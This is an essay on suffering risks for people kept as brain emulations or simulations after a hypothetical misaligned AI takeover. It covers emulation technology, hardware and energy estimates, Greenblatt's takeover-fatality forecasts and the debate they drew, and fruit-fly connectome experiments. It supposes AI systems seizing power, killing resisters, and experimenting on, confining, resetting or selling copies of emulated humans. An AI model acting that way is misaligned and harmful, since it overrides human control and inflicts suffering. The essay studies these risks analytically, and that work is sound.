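# Suffering risks for humans kept as running emulations or simulations

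## What it means to keep a person as a record that can be run

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular brain in software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a research plan for the field, describes scanning a brain's structure in detail and building a software model from the scan. The model would be so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it would behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. Nobody has done this to a human being. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single synapses is about a cubic millimetre, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

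Some writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence have nonetheless asked what would happen if the technology existed and the wrong party controlled it. An AI system that had taken power from humanity might keep people as scans or models of their brains instead of killing them or leaving them free. People kept this way could suffer, perhaps in many copies and for a very long time. The risk depends on an AI taking power, acquiring the records, being able to run them and doing so, and on someone suffering as a result.

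### One person, from scan to pause

Suppose an AI in that position scans the brain of a schoolteacher who has not agreed to it. With current methods for mapping synapses, the scan comes after her death. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how laboratories chemically fix the brain, remove it, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one under an electron microscope. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed that tiny medical devices might one day read a living brain, but they judged destructive scanning much easier. The process leaves a body and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of images (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Anything the teacher felt came before the scan, and the images themselves feel nothing.

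Those images, with whatever software later extracts from them, are a stored record, meaning data from which someone could reconstruct her but which nobody is running. It can sit on a shelf for a thousand years without changing. Nothing happens to her in it, and some would say that she is dead. With further work it becomes an executable record, which is complete enough to run on hardware its holder has.

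That further work may do harm, because getting an emulation to function probably takes trial runs. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a company's development of a fictional emulation called Emma in 2080. At first her processing is so disordered that it would be a stretch to credit her with beliefs or desires. After the computational equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she resembles a person dreaming or in psychosis, with disjointed sensations and emotions. She needs another million years or so before she can think coherently. Emma is built from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers, which accounts for at least some of the disorder, and a model of one schoolteacher might become coherent sooner. But a first attempt at the teacher would still need correcting, and each correction would have to be tested by running the emulation.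 So there could be a period in which someone already feels something but cannot report it.

Then the AI runs the record. The computer starts with a state of the teacher's brain, applies rules for how neurons and synapses change to calculate the state a moment later, and repeats. One such run is called an instance. The instance wakes with her memories up to the scan, and from then on there may well be a person who can be frightened or in pain. That depends on whether an emulation can be phenomenally conscious, by which Mogensen, Saad and Butlin mean that there is something it is like to be that individual, as there is in a dream but not in dreamless sleep. Some theories of consciousness rule this out for any computer, and others allow it.

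An instance's subjective time, the time it lives through, can run faster or slower than calendar time. In Bradley and Saad's story, one stage of testing lasts about ten million subjective years but takes just under two calendar years. Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run slower than a brain if computing power was the scarce resource.

Copying the teacher's file doesn't add to what anyone feels, but running the copy may. Two instances then remember the same classroom, and each continues separately without knowing what happens to the other. Emma's makers let her split a research problem into parts and give each part to a copy that runs just long enough to solve it and report back.

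A reset returns an instance to an earlier saved state and erases its memories of everything since. If the teacher spends a week in terror and the AI then restores her to Monday morning, she has still lived through that week, though she cannot remember it, complain of it or get used to it. Emma's makers reset her when she chooses badly in a test. They also reset her for efficiency, because they found that she does much bureaucratic work best when she believes she has just had a nap and is starting work after a holiday. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg said that "partial deaths", in which an emulation is destroyed and restored from backup without its latest memories, "do not seem as bad" as ordinary death. He may be right about what the person loses, but erasing the memory of suffering afterwards does not undo it.

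Finally, the AI can pause her, which means stopping the computation and keeping the latest state. The teacher feels nothing during a pause, and her next moment follows directly from her last, whether a second or a million years has passed outside. A paused instance resembles a stored record, except that it includes everything since the scan and can be restarted without further work. Sandberg told Gizmodo that an emulation might have rights and yet lead an existence "not worth experiencing", and asked when one should pull the plug, or whether one would store it indefinitely. A pause stops suffering only for as long as whoever controls the hardware keeps the computation stopped.

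### Emulations and coarser simulations

The teacher's case assumes an emulation, but an AI might make do with something cruder. For Sandberg and Bostrom, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce them, at some suitable level of description. They also give a formal version. Let a system S have a state x(t), receive inputs I and produce outputs O, according to

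x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system T, with its own state X(t) and rules F and G, simulates S if its outputs match those of S, within a tolerance, when it has the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. T emulates S if, in addition, F = f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of T's states. A simulation can therefore produce its outputs through any steps, but an emulation must go through the same steps as the original.

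Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding for brains. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the model's starting state will eventually make it diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated teacher who met this test would do things the real teacher might have done, but not necessarily what she would have done.

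Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Max Schons, who led the project, told the Allen Institute that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators.

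Simulating a person, unlike emulating one, doesn't require a scan. An AI could build a simulated person from someone's letters and recordings, or invent one who resembles nobody. Someone who dies before being scanned can't be emulated, but an AI could still build a model of them, and that model might be a different person who suffers.

Sandberg and Bostrom rank several levels of success for brain emulation. An "individual brain emulation" is closer in its activity to the original brain than any other brain is, and it keeps most of the person's memories and skills. Above it are a "mind emulation", which has the experiences the original would have had, and a "personal identity emulation", which is correctly described as the same person continuing. They don't examine these two levels because they consider them too hard to test. An AI that wanted to know how the teacher would behave could stop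 at the individual brain emulation, and it might have no reason to find out whether it had also produced a mind.

### What a record needs before it will run

On Sandberg and Bostrom's account, an emulation requires more than a complete scan or database of the brain's parts. Most obviously, it also needs a model of how those parts behave. A connectome maps the neurons and the connections between them, but electron microscopy reveals very little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues call the problem of inferring function from structure unsolved. Most of the experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report thought a working model would need a level of detail somewhere between the firing of single neurons and the chemical concentrations in compartments within them.

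Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for the least a model must have to count as an emulation, based on criteria such as the accuracy of its wiring, its range of cell types and its capacity to change with experience. A model can meet that standard and still copy the brain poorly. This is a concern for the person being emulated, because a poor copy might be a damaged mind.

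Sandberg and Bostrom's design also includes a body simulator, which turns the emulation's motor signals into movement and sends sensations back, and an environment simulator for the body to move in. A robot could replace both. They think that at first the emulation would strictly need only enough of a simulated body and environment to keep the brain functioning in the short term. For longer runs they think a body and communication are important, citing evidence that sensory or motor deprivation causes intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. Some learned control of the body resides in the spinal cord, so an emulation of the brain alone, attached to a generic cord, might spend subjective months essentially paralysed while it adapted. An AI could therefore run the teacher without giving her a usable body or anything to perceive, and this would take less work than treating her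 well.

The remaining requirement is hardware, which includes memory for the brain's state, processors to update it and fast links between them. The quickest signals cross a brain in about a millisecond, so Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that processors more than 300 kilometres apart would introduce delays that the original brain didn't have. A supervising program, which they call the "exoself" after the novelist Greg Egan, allocates computing power, makes backups and handles security. Anyone who controlled that program could pause, copy and reset the emulation.

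### Takeover, and the fates at issue

The holder here is an AI that has taken power in a misaligned takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt defines "takeover" as the seizure of effectively all power by AI systems that egregiously go against their developers' intentions and that no other human group controls. He excludes power gained through deals with humans that the systems largely honour. If such systems had no motive to keep people alive, he expects everyone to die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But a slight motive might be enough to prevent that, whether the AI cares a little itself or another party would offer it something in return for sparing people. The AI need not leave people free on an intact Earth, which takes the most resources. Keeping them in shelters takes fewer, and keeping them as scans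 takes fewer still. An AI could therefore keep people as records, preserving them in some sense while giving up almost nothing.

Greenblatt guesses that, if there is a takeover, about half of the people then living would die, and that extinction is about 25% likely. John Clark Levin replied in 2026 that either relatively few deaths or extinction is more likely than something in between, partly because humans would fight back. Neither forecast includes a probability for the teacher's fate. Greenblatt counts people uploaded without consent as dead if they would object on reflection, including because of what happens to them afterwards, so he would count her as dead even while an instance of her is running.

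What happens to the teacher may be a fate worse than death without being a suffering risk, or s-risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define an s-risk as one whose bad outcome would bring "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. One tortured teacher falls far short of this. One miserable lifetime for each person now alive would very probably fall short too, given how many humans and animals have already lived and suffered. To reach that scale, the suffering would have to be multiplied by copying people, running them faster and running them for longer. Sotala and Gloor have a separate category, the "net suffering outcome", in which people with predominantly unhappy lives outnumber those with predominantly happy ones. A single unhappy instance of each survivor could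 bring that about if hardly anyone else were left.

Nick Bostrom uses the related term "mind crime" for moral harm done inside an AI's own computation. Sotala and Gloor cite an example from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI creates simulations of humans detailed enough to be conscious, places them in various situations to study their psychology, and then destroys them. Besides scanned people, the victims of mind crime could include invented humans or the animals in a simulated re-run of evolution.

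This section considers four possible fates for emulated or simulated people. In experimentation, as in Bostrom's example, the AI puts instances through situations to learn how people work. In modelling, the AI has a narrower question, such as what a particular teacher would do if someone offered her a bribe, and answers it by running her, or a rougher model of her, many times under different circumstances. In indefinite confinement, people can neither leave nor die. The AI may want no information from them at all, and keeps them running because it has some faint preference that they continue or expects to trade them. An AI could also use any of these arrangements to threaten someone who cares about these people. In careless computation, the harm is unintended and perhaps unnoticed. For example, a body model might send constant pain signals, the software might lack a brain chemical, or a failed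 test run might be left on.

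## Cost estimates and the dispute over whether stored people would be run

An AI can do these things to the teacher only if it has the resources to store her record and run it. Estimates of the resources needed differ by a factor of up to a thousand trillion, because nobody knows how much of a brain's detail an emulation must include. Whether an AI with only the Sun's energy could run everyone at once depends on the true figure. For an AI that went on to control whole galaxies, almost any of the estimates would be a tiny fraction of its resources, so the dispute is about whether it would choose to run people.

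### Hardware for one person

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in their 2008 plan that emulating one human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations (single arithmetic steps) per second, and between 5 × 10¹⁵ and 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits of storage. The smaller storage figure would fit on about twenty large hard drives. The larger one is roughly a million times the size of the raw images from a brain scan.

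Each added layer of biological detail multiplies the computation needed to emulate a brain. In the least demanding model that Sandberg and Bostrom list, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold, which takes about 5 operations per millisecond of brain time. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the electric currents through the cell's membrane, takes about 1,200. A more faithful model divides the neuron into compartments, each of which needs roughly as much computation as a whole undivided neuron. A brain with 10¹¹ neurons and 10⁴ compartments per neuron has 10¹⁵ compartments. Emulating a brain with the simplest neurons therefore takes 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, before counting synapses, while using Hodgkin-Huxley compartments takes 1.2 × 10²¹. Modeling the chemistry inside the compartments takes even more. AI Impacts (2015) lists requirements of 10¹⁸,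 10²² and 10²⁵ operations per second for the three levels of detail that participants in the Oxford workshop thought most plausible.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computation for two models by counting the operations for one neuron and one synapse, then multiplying by the number of each in a brain. The simpler model uses threshold neurons. The more detailed one uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments, and synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. A 2026 essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, sets out the arithmetic for the detailed model in an appendix written mostly by Anthropic's AI model Claude. Each synapse takes about 8 operations per step, and the computer takes 10,000 steps per second of brain time, so one synapse needs 80,000 operations per second. A brain's roughly 170 trillion synapses need 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,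 and its 86 billion neurons add 2% to that. At 16 bytes per synapse, the working memory comes to 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). The project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives round figures of 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes.

Even the detailed model leaves out a good deal, including the brain's support cells, the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions, and the lasting changes in synapses that let a person form new memories. The essay estimates that adding these synaptic changes would roughly double both figures, to 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and 5 petabytes.

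It also describes a way to greatly reduce the computation required. Neurons in the cortex fire between one and five times a second on average, so when a program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, nearly all the updates are to synapses that have received no new signal. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal reached it would do between a fiftieth and a tenth of the total computation. Less precise arithmetic would roughly halve the remainder, lowering the requirement to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected the two kinds of program to be about equally fast, but their formula updated each neuron at every step, not each of its thousands of synapses.

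So 10¹⁸ is a reasonable estimate for a moderately detailed emulation that can remember what happens to it. The true figure could be higher, because the brain may depend on processes that none of these models include.

A cruder simulated person could need much less computing power. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second would reproduce a brain's competence in a brain-like way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) counts 10¹⁶ as one "brain-equivalent", but warns that this is a unit of measurement and that this much computing would not necessarily reproduce a human mind. Neither figure is for copying a particular brain. An AI that needed only a rough likeness of the teacher might get it with a thousandth of the computing power an emulation would need.

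Counts of operations also overstate how fast the hardware would run, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that even the simplest human-scale model would need about 20,000 graphics processors and would still run slowly because of this waiting. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 such processors, at 1/120 of the speed of a living brain.

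### Storing and running eight billion people

Storing people would be easier than running them. The 2026 essay allows about 100 bits to describe each synapse, or about 2 petabytes for one person's wiring. Eight billion people would need 1.6 × 10²⁵ bytes. That would fill about 530 billion of the 30-terabyte hard drives now on sale, or 67 per person. At 0.7 kilograms each, the drives would weigh about 370 million tonnes, a fifth of the world's annual steel output. An AI that controlled the world's industry could eventually build that many, and a drive uses no power while it sits on a shelf.

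The AI would benefit from deleting the scan images once it had extracted the wiring, because the images take up about 500,000 times as much space as the wiring data. If each record needed as much detail as the top of the 2008 range, the drives needed to store everyone would weigh about three and a half times as much as the Moon.

Running people also takes power. According to the essay, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 67 trillion operations per second of the kind suited to brain models. (Its faster circuits are built for the dense tables of numbers in AI models and can't be used for a brain's sparse connections.) The chip draws up to 700 watts, so it performs about 10¹¹ operations per joule. If running one person in real time takes 10¹⁸ operations per second, it needs 10 million watts, and running eight billion people needs 8 × 10¹⁶ watts.

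For comparison, the world uses about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.5 × 10¹² watts. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of detail, with the same chip.

| Operations per second, per person | Power per person | Power for eight billion | Against world electricity use | Against the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
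| 10¹⁵ | 10 kilowatts | 8 × 10¹³ watts | 23 times | 1 part in 5 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ | 10 megawatts | 8 × 10¹⁶ watts | 23,000 times | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 10²² | 100 gigawatts | 8 × 10²⁰ watts | 230 million times | 1 part in 500,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 100 terawatts | 8 × 10²³ watts | 230 billion times | 1 part in 500 |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁹ watts | 8 × 10²⁸ watts | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ times | 210 times |

At 10¹⁸, an AI confined to Earth couldn't run everyone at full speed on present-day chips, because that would take nearly half the sunlight that strikes the planet. The electricity the world now uses could run about 350,000 people, but there would be enough chips for only 2,000. The essay projects a world stock equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026 and allows 20,000 per emulation, mostly for memory. An AI that had built solar collectors in space, however, could run all eight billion people on a five-billionth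 of the Sun's output.

At the 10³⁰ estimate, that conclusion fails. Running one person would take 57 times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the Sun's entire output could run only about 38 million people. An AI limited to the solar system would have to choose whom to run, run people slowly, or build better chips. Chips a thousand times as efficient would reduce the power needed to run everyone to about a fifth of the Sun's output.

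These estimates don't include making the records. The essay estimates that scanning one brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, even with much faster optics than laboratories now use. Scanning eight billion brains would take 1.3 × 10¹⁴ microscope-years. An AI that wanted to scan everyone would need an enormous scanning industry, or would have to preserve the brains chemically and scan them over a long period. It could scan a few thousand people much sooner.

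### Greenblatt's case that a slight motive could suffice

In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how much keeping people would reduce the resources the AI eventually controls, including those in other galaxies. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. This would reduce its eventual resources by well under a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, his word for emulated people, might reduce those resources by a trillionth or less.

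The delay matters more than the upkeep because the universe is expanding, and some galaxies move permanently out of reach while the AI waits. Greenblatt estimates that letting humans have an entire star in the long term would use far less than one part in 10²⁰ of all galactic resources.

On this scale the uncertainty about hardware hardly matters. A billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each contain 10²⁰ stars, and the 210 Suns needed to run everyone at 10³⁰ operations per second would be about two parts in 10¹⁸ of that. The level of detail would limit what an AI could do with only one star, but with this many stars it could run everyone at any level in the table.

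Sparing people would take so few resources that a slight motive might be enough. Greenblatt suggests that any concern the AI had for people could be a by-product of its training. An alien civilisation that the AI meets could also offer it something in return for sparing them. So could a distant party that it never meets, through what decision theorists call acausal trade, in which each side does the other a favour because it predicts that the other will reason the same way. Or the AI might suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers would reward it for sparing people.

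He puts the chance that the AI has at least a slight motive at perhaps 85%. If it does, there is about a 20% chance that the motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AI is very impatient, is racing against rivals, or never gets round to something so minor. That leaves about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough.

He uses these guesses to forecast deaths. Of the 25% chance of extinction, about 15 percentage points come from industrial expansion, 5 from the takeover itself, and 4 from AIs that actively want people dead or want to do something equivalent to killing them. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll is about half of everyone alive at the time. The possibility of storing people with few resources matters mainly for the deaths from industrial expansion. A slight preference for keeping people alive would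 not outweigh an AI's reason to kill those who might resist it.

In the comments below his notes, Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic. He gave about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on people. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide the incentive, assuming the AI is interested in such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25% to 35%. One commenter gave kindness at most a 25% chance and thought trade very unlikely to save people from something like death. None of these numbers comes from a model or data, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

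Greenblatt doesn't think that uploading people against their will accounts for much of the risk. Scanning people requires rounding them up, as moving them into shelters does, so the delays are similar. An AI that kept people for their own sake would therefore save little time by overriding their wishes, and Greenblatt finds it natural that such an AI would upload unwilling people only if it had no better option. Counting unwilling uploads as deaths makes little difference to his estimates.

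That is a good reason to expect a mildly kind AI to leave people in their bodies. It doesn't apply to an AI that wants the records for its own purposes, such as research or prediction, and doesn't care what the people would prefer. His figures also explicitly exclude humans whom an AI might later simulate without deriving them from anyone now alive.

### Distorted preferences and backups for sale

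Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied to Greenblatt on Twitter. The two agree that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future, and that the best people could hope for under it is something like life in a zoo. But Soares expects any weak preference about humans to come out distorted. He thinks existing humans probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy an AI that wanted human-like things around, and that even if they were, the result would still be bad.

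A commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggested that an AI's wish for humans might be satisfied with a crude imitation, as a child's wish for a pet may be satisfied with a plush animal. An imitation that felt nothing would not suffer, but a damaged or altered person could suffer from the AI's version of care.

Soares also doubted that an AI would keep backups of people and sell them to aliens. He thought this outcome was too specific to deserve a probability above 50%, which he took Greenblatt to be giving it, and he expected most versions of it to involve a step that people would call death. After that step, he said, it becomes unclear what "death" means. The AI might sell copies of the same person several times. Someone might first wake billions of years later in an alien zoo, or with a mind that the aliens had altered. Soares thought such cases were too exotic, and too close to death, to need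 a caveat whenever someone says that everyone would die.

They matter more for a suffering risk because each describes a record passing to a holder whose intentions nobody knows. What happened to the teacher would then depend entirely on what the buyer of her record wanted.

A commenter who debated Greenblatt argued that the prospect of trade would give an AI reason to store people as information rather than keep them in bodies. The AI would have to decide what to do with people before it knew whether buyers existed or what they wanted. Some buyers might want humans living freely in an intact solar system, others might want an attractive zoo, and others might prefer copies that had never been run. With stored records, the AI could still make any of these sales, since a buyer could rebuild bodies and even a solar system from the information. Greenblatt answered that it would be rather surprising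 if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that the humans would find as bad as death.

His answer works best if the AI can sell only once, like a seller with one painting who must choose between a museum and a vandal. But the AI would be selling a file, so it could supply both kinds of buyer. A benevolent buyer would protect the teacher only by paying for every copy, or for a promise that the AI would make no more, and would need a way to check that it kept the promise. Still, the scenario requires buyers who exist, want humans, and can reach the AI or make a bargain without reaching it, and nobody has any evidence of such buyers.

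### Costs as fractions and costs in galaxies

Another objection is that a slight preference for keeping people might not be enough. A billionth of the AI's resources might be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and the AI might see no reason to give that up for something it only slightly prefers. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared this to shopping for fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. They buy only peaches, unless they also want variety. Similarly, an AI that chose its favorite use for each galaxy might never choose to keep people, even though it would rather have people than not, all else being equal.

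Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent will give up a small share of its resources, however large the total. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critic thought this described humans well but was a poor fit for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward. Another commenter thought that ignoring absolute amounts would handicap an advanced mind, so training would be unlikely to produce that tendency.

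Neither side has evidence about an AI of the relevant kind. But Greenblatt's argument requires both low costs and an AI whose values include some fixed allowance for people or a rule against destroying them, and the cost estimates don't show how likely those values are.

The objection is also much stronger against keeping bodies than against running emulations. One commenter estimated that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform 10³⁵ operations per second. If a comfortable human life uses matter weighing a hundred times as much as the person, each second of it displaces about 10³⁹ operations, which the commenter took as a decisive reason not to expect people to survive in their bodies. On the same assumptions, an emulation running at 10¹⁸ operations per second displaces 10²¹ times less, and one running at 10³⁰ still displaces 10⁹ times less.

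Scanning everyone first would still delay the AI. But if it had already made the records for some other reason, scanning would cause no further delay, and running the records would take almost no resources, even in absolute terms.

### Records that stay paused

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggested that an AI might leave stored uploads paused until it had some use for them, such as a meeting with aliens who value biological minds. Paused uploads require fewer resources than running ones. The commenter argued that because such a meeting is very unlikely, the people in storage would be effectively dead.

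Greenblatt agreed that uploads nobody ever restarts count as dead. But he expected some of them to be run if there was "literally any motive to run them", because doing so would take very few resources on a cosmic scale.

The worked example supports him on resources, since even in the row with the highest computing requirements, a single star could power tens of millions of running people. His answer about motives is weaker, because the fruit-shopping objection applies here too. An AI that always puts its hardware to the best available use will run a person only when that is the best use, so a faint wish to see the teacher awake again may never be enough. An AI that keeps records for sale might even have a reason not to run them, if its likely customers prefer copies that nobody has run.

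An AI is unlikely to run stored people for useful work. The 2026 essay estimates that running one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, making an hour of its thinking 40 to 200 times as expensive as hiring a human expert. The same chips could serve between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The cost of emulation would fall after a takeover, but so would the cost of the AI's other options, and a mind designed for a task should still do it more cheaply than a copied brain. An AI has an obvious reason to run enormous numbers of artificial workers, which might also suffer, but it would run an emulated person only if it wanted something that required a human.

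The essay describes training a smaller network, which would take less computation to run, to copy an emulation's behaviour. But to capture how someone's thoughts and beliefs develop over months or years, the developer might have to run the full emulation for that long to produce the training data. So an AI that wanted a model needing less computation might first put the emulated person through years of subjective time.

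People who are stored and never restarted lose everything that death takes away, but they don't suffer. A paused humanity is therefore a catastrophe but not a suffering risk. It can become one later, because the records remain and whoever holds them may acquire a motive to run them at any time. Greenblatt's definition of extinction covers deaths within 300 years of the takeover, and a record could be kept far longer than that. Running stored people takes few resources, but an AI with no use for the teacher would still have no reason to wake her.

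## Experiments with brain emulation and what experts forecast

Everything so far assumes that the AI can turn a scan of the teacher into a running emulation. Nobody has yet emulated any animal so that the result behaves as that particular animal would have. Researchers published the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and still can't emulate the worm. The fruit fly is now the most instructive case, because several groups have run a fly's wiring inside a simulated body and disagree about what the wiring contributed.

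### A fly's wiring in a virtual body

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections. In the same year Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model by adding some of the simplest rules in use for how neurons behave. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, reuses their model and gives its equations:

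τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g,  τₛ dg/dt = −g.

Here v is a neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has received from other neurons. Input moves the voltage away from rest and fades over about τₛ = 5 milliseconds, while the voltage leaks back towards rest over about τₘ = 20 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each neuron it connects to receives an input 1.8 milliseconds later, equal to the number of synapses between them multiplied by a fixed weight of 0.275 millivolts. The input is positive or negative depending on which chemical the sending neuron probably releases. At this weight, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

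Every neuron in Shiu's model has the same constants, so neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Even so, the model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a loop with four steps. First, an event in the virtual world, such as dust settling on the antennae, activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model. Second, the computer works out the next 15 milliseconds of brain activity. Third, software reads a few output neurons that the team picked by hand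 and translates their activity into simple commands. Two types of neuron control steering, for example, and another sets the walking speed. Fourth, the body carries out the commands, which changes what it senses and restarts the loop.

A real fly has more than a thousand of these descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. About 15,000 neurons in the cord then turn those signals into leg movements. Eon's model had no nerve cord. Its walking came from controllers that other researchers had already trained to imitate real flies. Eon Systems compared its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let you predict roughly where the car will go without modelling the engine. The company also acknowledged that the visual activity in its model was "somewhat decorative", because it had little effect on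 the fly's behaviour, and that the model largely lacked learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

Neuroscientists objected to the word "upload" partly because the body was already programmed to walk. A short script that made it groom when dusty, eat when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation, which itself promotes brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a pre-programmed body can make even the output of a random generator look like a fly's behaviour.

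They also objected that an upload should be a copy of a particular individual. The fly behind the FlyWire connectome may have learned to avoid certain smells, but nobody has shown that the model contains any of its memories. Andregg replied that he didn't think of uploading as all or nothing. Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly was not a "full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

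### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx*, which describes a deliberately absurd version of the same kind of model. The team connected the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs, to a virtual fly's body. One artificial network fed the body's sensations into the worm model, and another, the decoder, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The team kept the worm model's parameters fixed and trained the two networks by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewarded them for matching the movements of real flies.

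The chimera walked like a fly, which worms can't do, so its walking can't be evidence that the worm was emulated faithfully. Brunton's team argued that the decoder had done all the learning and that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's.

The journal eLife published the paper with three expert reviews. One reviewer noted that the team hadn't tried a random network and asked for that test. Another noted that worms crawl by rhythmic undulation, so the decoder might have used a real rhythm in the worm's wiring. In that case the worm model would have contributed more to the behavior, but it still wouldn't be a model of a fly. The third reviewer asked whether anything in the trained model would have shown that it was meaningful if the team had used a fly's connectome and got the sensory feedback right.

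There is no agreed way to tell, and Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main obstacles. The problem also affects more careful work than Eon's. For example, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller built on the fly's own connectome and then trained to move a virtual body. Training can produce good walking with settings that differ from the fly's own.

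### Running the wiring without training

One way round this is to leave the model untrained. In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues did this in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, using a newer connectome that covers a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They ran its 172,433 neurons with Shiu's constants unchanged and connected them to a virtual body through two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for the legs. Twenty simulated flies each walked through nine arenas containing 32 odour sources in all, and reached 95% of them on average. The flies reached 18% when the researchers shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections, and 2% when they replayed the leg commands with the senses off. This looked like good evidence that the real wiring produced the navigation.

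In November Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment and traced the fly's navigation to one of the rules, which turned the fly towards the source by slowing the legs on the side where the smell was stronger. The brain model contributed a single number to this, computed from neurons that represent whether a smell is attractive. With the rule switched off, the fly with intact wiring reached 1.9 of the 32 sources, no better than a random walk. With the rule on and the number fixed at +1, it reached 23.5. Under the same settings, a fly with shuffled wiring reached 22.9, and one with the relevant part of its brain disabled reached 24.8.

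The rebuilt fly never matched the original score, reaching 22.8 sources in the standard test against 30.25 for Minnick and colleagues, so the two set-ups differ in some way that nobody has identified. But the pattern of results was the same, and the explanation fits it. In this set-up, a fly with a scrambled brain found food as well as one with an intact brain, as long as one number was set correctly.

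Muñoz Arias also ran two complete fly nervous systems, one female and one male, without that rule. Both extended the proboscis when sugar touched the mouthparts, and both resisted a push on a leg joint. The leg circuits also produced a rhythm when run as a smoother model of firing rates. But the six legs never coordinated well enough to walk, and the flies couldn't stay upright in the air. This may be partly because the models lacked synapse strengths, most electrical junctions between neurons, and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits.

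One such omission affects the escape response. Minnick and colleagues stimulated the model's neurons that detect approaching objects, and this excited the giant fibre, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, but the signal went no further. In a living fly, it crosses to the jump muscle's neuron through an electrical junction, which the connectome doesn't show. Once the researchers added the junction by hand, the signal passed.

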